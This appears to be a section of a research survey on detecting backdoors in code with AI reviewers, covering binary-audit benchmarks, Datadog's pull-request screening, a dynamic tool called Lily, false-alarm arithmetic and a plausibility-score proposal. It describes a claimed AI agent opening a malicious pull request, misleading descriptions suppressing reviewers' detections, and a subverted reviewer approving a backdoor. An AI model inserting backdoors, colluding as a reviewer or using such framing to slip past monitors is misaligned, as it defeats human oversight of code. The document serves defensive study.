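BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the software company Quesma, tests whether AI agents can find a backdoor in a compiled program without its source code. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues added backdoors by hand to several open-source programs, including a web server and a remote-login server (*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, 2026). The agents could use standard tools that turn machine code back into something like C. In most tasks they had to name the function that contained the backdoor, so correctly guessing that one existed was not enough.

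The researchers acknowledge that a skilled person could have spotted these backdoors fairly easily. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 49% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 37%. On clean programs, the models falsely reported problems 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001%.

One of the backdoors was seven lines long and ran commands that arrived in a certain kind of network message. Opus 4.6 found the right function and the call that ran the commands, but classified the call as probably a legitimate feature for running scripts. It never checked where the commands came from. In another program, Gemini 3 Pro described in detail a backdoor that did not exist, in code that only reads a number. Both explanations sound reasonable, so a user could not have told from the text alone that they were wrong.

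A later table, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 26 models and 33 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% with no false alarms at its highest effort setting, but only 9% without that setting.

The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 33 tasks are far too few to establish a rate near 0.001%. Doing so with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 clean programs with no false alarms. The best models in the table date from early 2026, and current ones may do better. But in August, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) still found that agents struggled with executables, even though they were strong with source code.

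### Reviewing changes to source code

Datadog, a monitoring software company, uses a model to review nearly 10,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a week. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues) reports that the first prototype flagged more than 10% of harmless changes as malicious. Six months of work on the prompts, the test data and a list of safe patterns brought this below 0.03%.

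The team also reports a score above 93.5% for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Together with the 0.03% false-alarm rate, this implies that the system caught at least 87% of the malicious changes in the test set. The set had only hundreds of changes, too few to measure a rate of 0.03%, so that rate presumably comes from the months when Datadog ran the system on live code.

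In a newer version, a cheap model screens every change, and a stronger one investigates any it flags, for instance by looking at the author's history. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that this second stage cut false alarms on 690 test changes from 17 to none. The stated accuracy of 99.86% means one error remained, and since there were no false alarms, it must have been a missed malicious change. The system also detected 95.5% of a collection of known malicious packages. Datadog assembled these test sets itself and offers the system to customers. Also, the detection rate for known attacks may not carry over to new ones.

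The reviewer has caught at least one real attack by another AI system. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes an account that claimed to be an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.5. On 27 February 2026, it opened a malicious pull request in one of Datadog's public projects, and the reviewer raised an alert about 33 seconds later. By then, Datadog's automatic build system had run the attacker's command, which failed. A second attempt 18 minutes later executed, and the agent pushed a harmless change to a side branch. The reviewer flagged that attempt too, but it was Datadog's permission restrictions that kept the attacker away from the main code.

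Results from independent tests are more mixed. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, mostly small ones with public weights. The models caught most malicious packages but often flagged safe ones. They were worse at identifying what made a package malicious, especially if this depended on context or on the package author's intent. The researchers recommend using models only to choose which packages a person should examine. The detection test used just ten malicious packages, so the scores for individual models are rough.

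Malicious packages often contain code that looks suspicious, such as a command that sends passwords to a stranger. A flaw that resembles an ordinary mistake is harder to recognise. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and their 435 harmless counterparts. In one part of the study, 49% to 55% of the pieces that the models flagged were vulnerable, compared with the 50% expected from flagging at random. The models had to explain each verdict in ten words or fewer, which may have limited their reasoning.

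The code alone doesn't always determine whether a flaw is exploitable. The same flaw might be exploitable on one network but unreachable on another that blocks the necessary connection. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has released a benchmark in which 2,707 challenges combine the same code with different environments.

### Watching what a changed program does

A tool can also look for backdoors by running the program, without any AI model. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, present Lily, which compares a program before and after a change. It generates inputs automatically for ten minutes and records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Lily raises an alarm if an input leads to a combination of requests that meets two conditions:

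1. The new version does not make this combination in its ordinary tests.
2. The old version does not make it when given the same input.

The first condition prevents alarms about legitimate new features, and the second prevents alarms about oddities that were already there. Lily caught 90% of backdoored commits (single recorded changes) and flagged 0.2% of safe ones. For releases, which bundle many changes, it caught 83% of backdoored ones and flagged 4.3% of safe ones. With each alarm, it supplies the input that caused it and identifies the code to inspect, which is under a dozen lines.

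These results come from only 13 backdoored commits and 50 backdoored releases. Lily needs an earlier version to compare with, so it cannot find a backdoor that was there from the start. It also misses any backdoor that its generated inputs do not trigger.

### How many alarms are false

The number of false alarms a team must investigate for each real backdoor depends on how rare backdoors are:

false alarms per backdoor caught = (harmless changes × share flagged) ÷ (malicious changes × share caught)

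Nobody has measured how often code models insert backdoors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one change in 10,000 is malicious. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on executables, the calculation is

(9,999 × 0.17) ÷ (1 × 0.49) ≈ 3,500

The table applies the same assumption to other measured rates. They come from different tests, so it does not rank the tools.

| Reviewer | Malicious items caught | Harmless items flagged | False alarms per backdoor caught |
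|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, executables | 49% | 17% | about 3,500 |
| Lily, releases | 83% | 4.3% | about 520 |
| Lily, commits | 90% | 0.2% | about 22 |
| Datadog's first system, pull requests | 87% | 0.03% | 3 to 4 |

For routine review, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising Gemini's detection rate from 49% to 100% would only halve the number of false alarms per backdoor caught, while cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.03% would reduce that number to about six. At Datadog's volume, the prototype's 10% false-alarm rate would have meant 1,000 false alarms a week. A rate of 0.03% would mean about three, which a security team can investigate properly.

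Even this rate may be too high if backdoors are rarer. If one change in a million is malicious, Datadog's figures imply about 345 false alarms for each backdoor caught, and people who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss the real alarm too. A reviewer with a high false-alarm rate is more useful when there is already another reason to suspect a particular program.

A second stage helps because it can more thoroughly examine the few changes that the first stage flags, but it cannot catch a backdoor that the first stage missed. Datadog therefore made its first stage err on the side of flagging changes, which may partly explain why that stage raised 17 false alarms on 690 test changes.

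Most serious flaws are also accidental. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that its reviewing agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days and found 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems, or about seven critical and 88 high-severity problems per 10,000 commits. A backdoor disguised as a mistake could be among them, and a developer could fix it without learning that the model had inserted it deliberately.

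### How a description changes the verdict

A reviewer usually gets context along with the code, such as who wrote the change, what the author says about it and what earlier checks found. Shahriar and colleagues varied this context and the wording of the reviewer's task while keeping the code the same, and all eight models changed some of their verdicts. In C and C++, two ways of describing the stakes changed the share of vulnerable code that models flagged by an average of 25 percentage points.

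False alarms rose and fell by nearly the same amount as correct detections. The context therefore changed how often the models flagged code, but did not make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. In a simulated attack, misleading context suppressed up to 97% of a reviewer's previous detections. Instructing the reviewer to ignore the context did not solve the problem.

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with agents that could search the project's code before deciding. Each of the benchmark's 1,062 pull requests undoes a real security fix and has a misleading description. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 performed best of the eight models, followed by GLM-5, a Chinese model. For one type of description, more than 80% of the changes that GLM-5 wrongly approved were ones it had rejected with other descriptions.

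The benchmark contains no harmless pull requests, so a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Melo and colleagues also kept only changes that Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano had wrongly approved, which partly explains those two models' poor results. The comparison between descriptions is more reliable because the code is the same.

Reviewers sometimes rejected code without understanding the danger. For one class of memory error, Opus 4.7 cited the security problem only 30% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 20%. Reviewers often described the programming mistake without saying that an attacker could exploit it. A developer who reads such a comment might treat the problem as minor.

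Melo and colleagues recommend that a review system list the author's claims, then check each one against the code, the tests and the project's history. This is sensible for AI-written changes too, because the model that writes the code usually also writes the description.

### Reviewers that resemble the author

Using a second model does not guarantee an independent review. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself.

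To measure similarity, the researchers had to allow for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1% by chance, so they will agree on 82% even if their mistakes are unrelated. An earlier measure, on which Goel and colleagues based theirs, therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

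If these two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. The researchers' version also accounts for each model's confidence and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

The correlation between similarity and the judges' scores averaged 0.84 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Some of this arises because more accurate models also resemble good judges more closely, but controlling for accuracy still left a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate.

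These judges marked exam-style answers, and the study involved no deliberate concealment. The result still suggests that a reviewer may overlook a flaw because it would have written the same thing, much as separately generated programs often fail on the same inputs. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents should replace human inspection, acknowledges this risk when one family of models both writes and reviews code. It recommends specialised security models for the final approval, and reviewers that can answer "I don't know".

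These tests also assume that the reviewer is trying to find the problem. A subverted reviewer could recognise a backdoor and approve it anyway.

### McDanel's plausibility score

McDanel proposes a way to use several models without asking any of them for an opinion. Each model writes its own program for the same request, and the other models then score how ordinary its text looks to them. The calculation goes as follows:

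1. Take one candidate program and one of the other models.
2. For each token in the program, find the probability that this model would have given it after the preceding tokens, and take the logarithm.
3. Average these logarithms over the whole program.
4. Repeat this with every other model, average the results and reverse the sign.

The user chooses the program with the lowest score, which is the one to which the other models assign the highest probability. If one subverted model inserts something strange, the honest models should assign that text a low probability, which raises the program's score.

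McDanel assumes that the models have diverse origins, so that they do not all share the same hidden weakness. The paper also assumes that the malicious alteration is large relative to the program, because the score is an average over all the text.

The second assumption is a serious limitation. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token program look very strange, the other 990 still supply 99% of the terms in the average. Real backdoors can be small, like the seven-line one that Opus 4.6 explained away. The score also measures how unusual the text is, not how dangerous it is, so an insecure shortcut that many programmers use may score as ordinary and a correct but original solution as strange.

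McDanel reports no experiment, so the method has no measured detection or false-alarm rate. The user also needs the probabilities that each model assigns to text it did not write, and a company that offers its model only as a service might not provide them.

### Opinions and proofs

A reviewer's approval means only that the reviewer reported no problem given the information provided, and rewriting the program's description may change the verdict. If the proof checker is sound, a checked proof holds regardless of the description or who wrote the program, but it covers only the property that was proved.

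A reviewer's report of a backdoor can be much stronger evidence than its approval, because the report can include an input that triggers the backdoor. Anyone can then run the program on that input in a sandbox to see what happens. No equivalent test can confirm that a reviewer has overlooked nothing. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which tested eight models on five applications, concludes that deterministic checks must confirm the models' findings to keep false alarms under control.

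Review is still necessary wherever nobody has stated what the program must do. A password-reset page that stores working reset links where every employee can see them may break no stated rule, but a human or AI reviewer can notice the problem. Reviewers can also notice a new dependency that the program does not need, and problems in the build files and unproved connecting code that validators leave out.

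Specifications need review too, and reviewing them is often a better use of a reviewer's attention than reading every line of the program. If the reviewer finds a missing condition, the user can add it, and a machine can then check every later version of the program against it.
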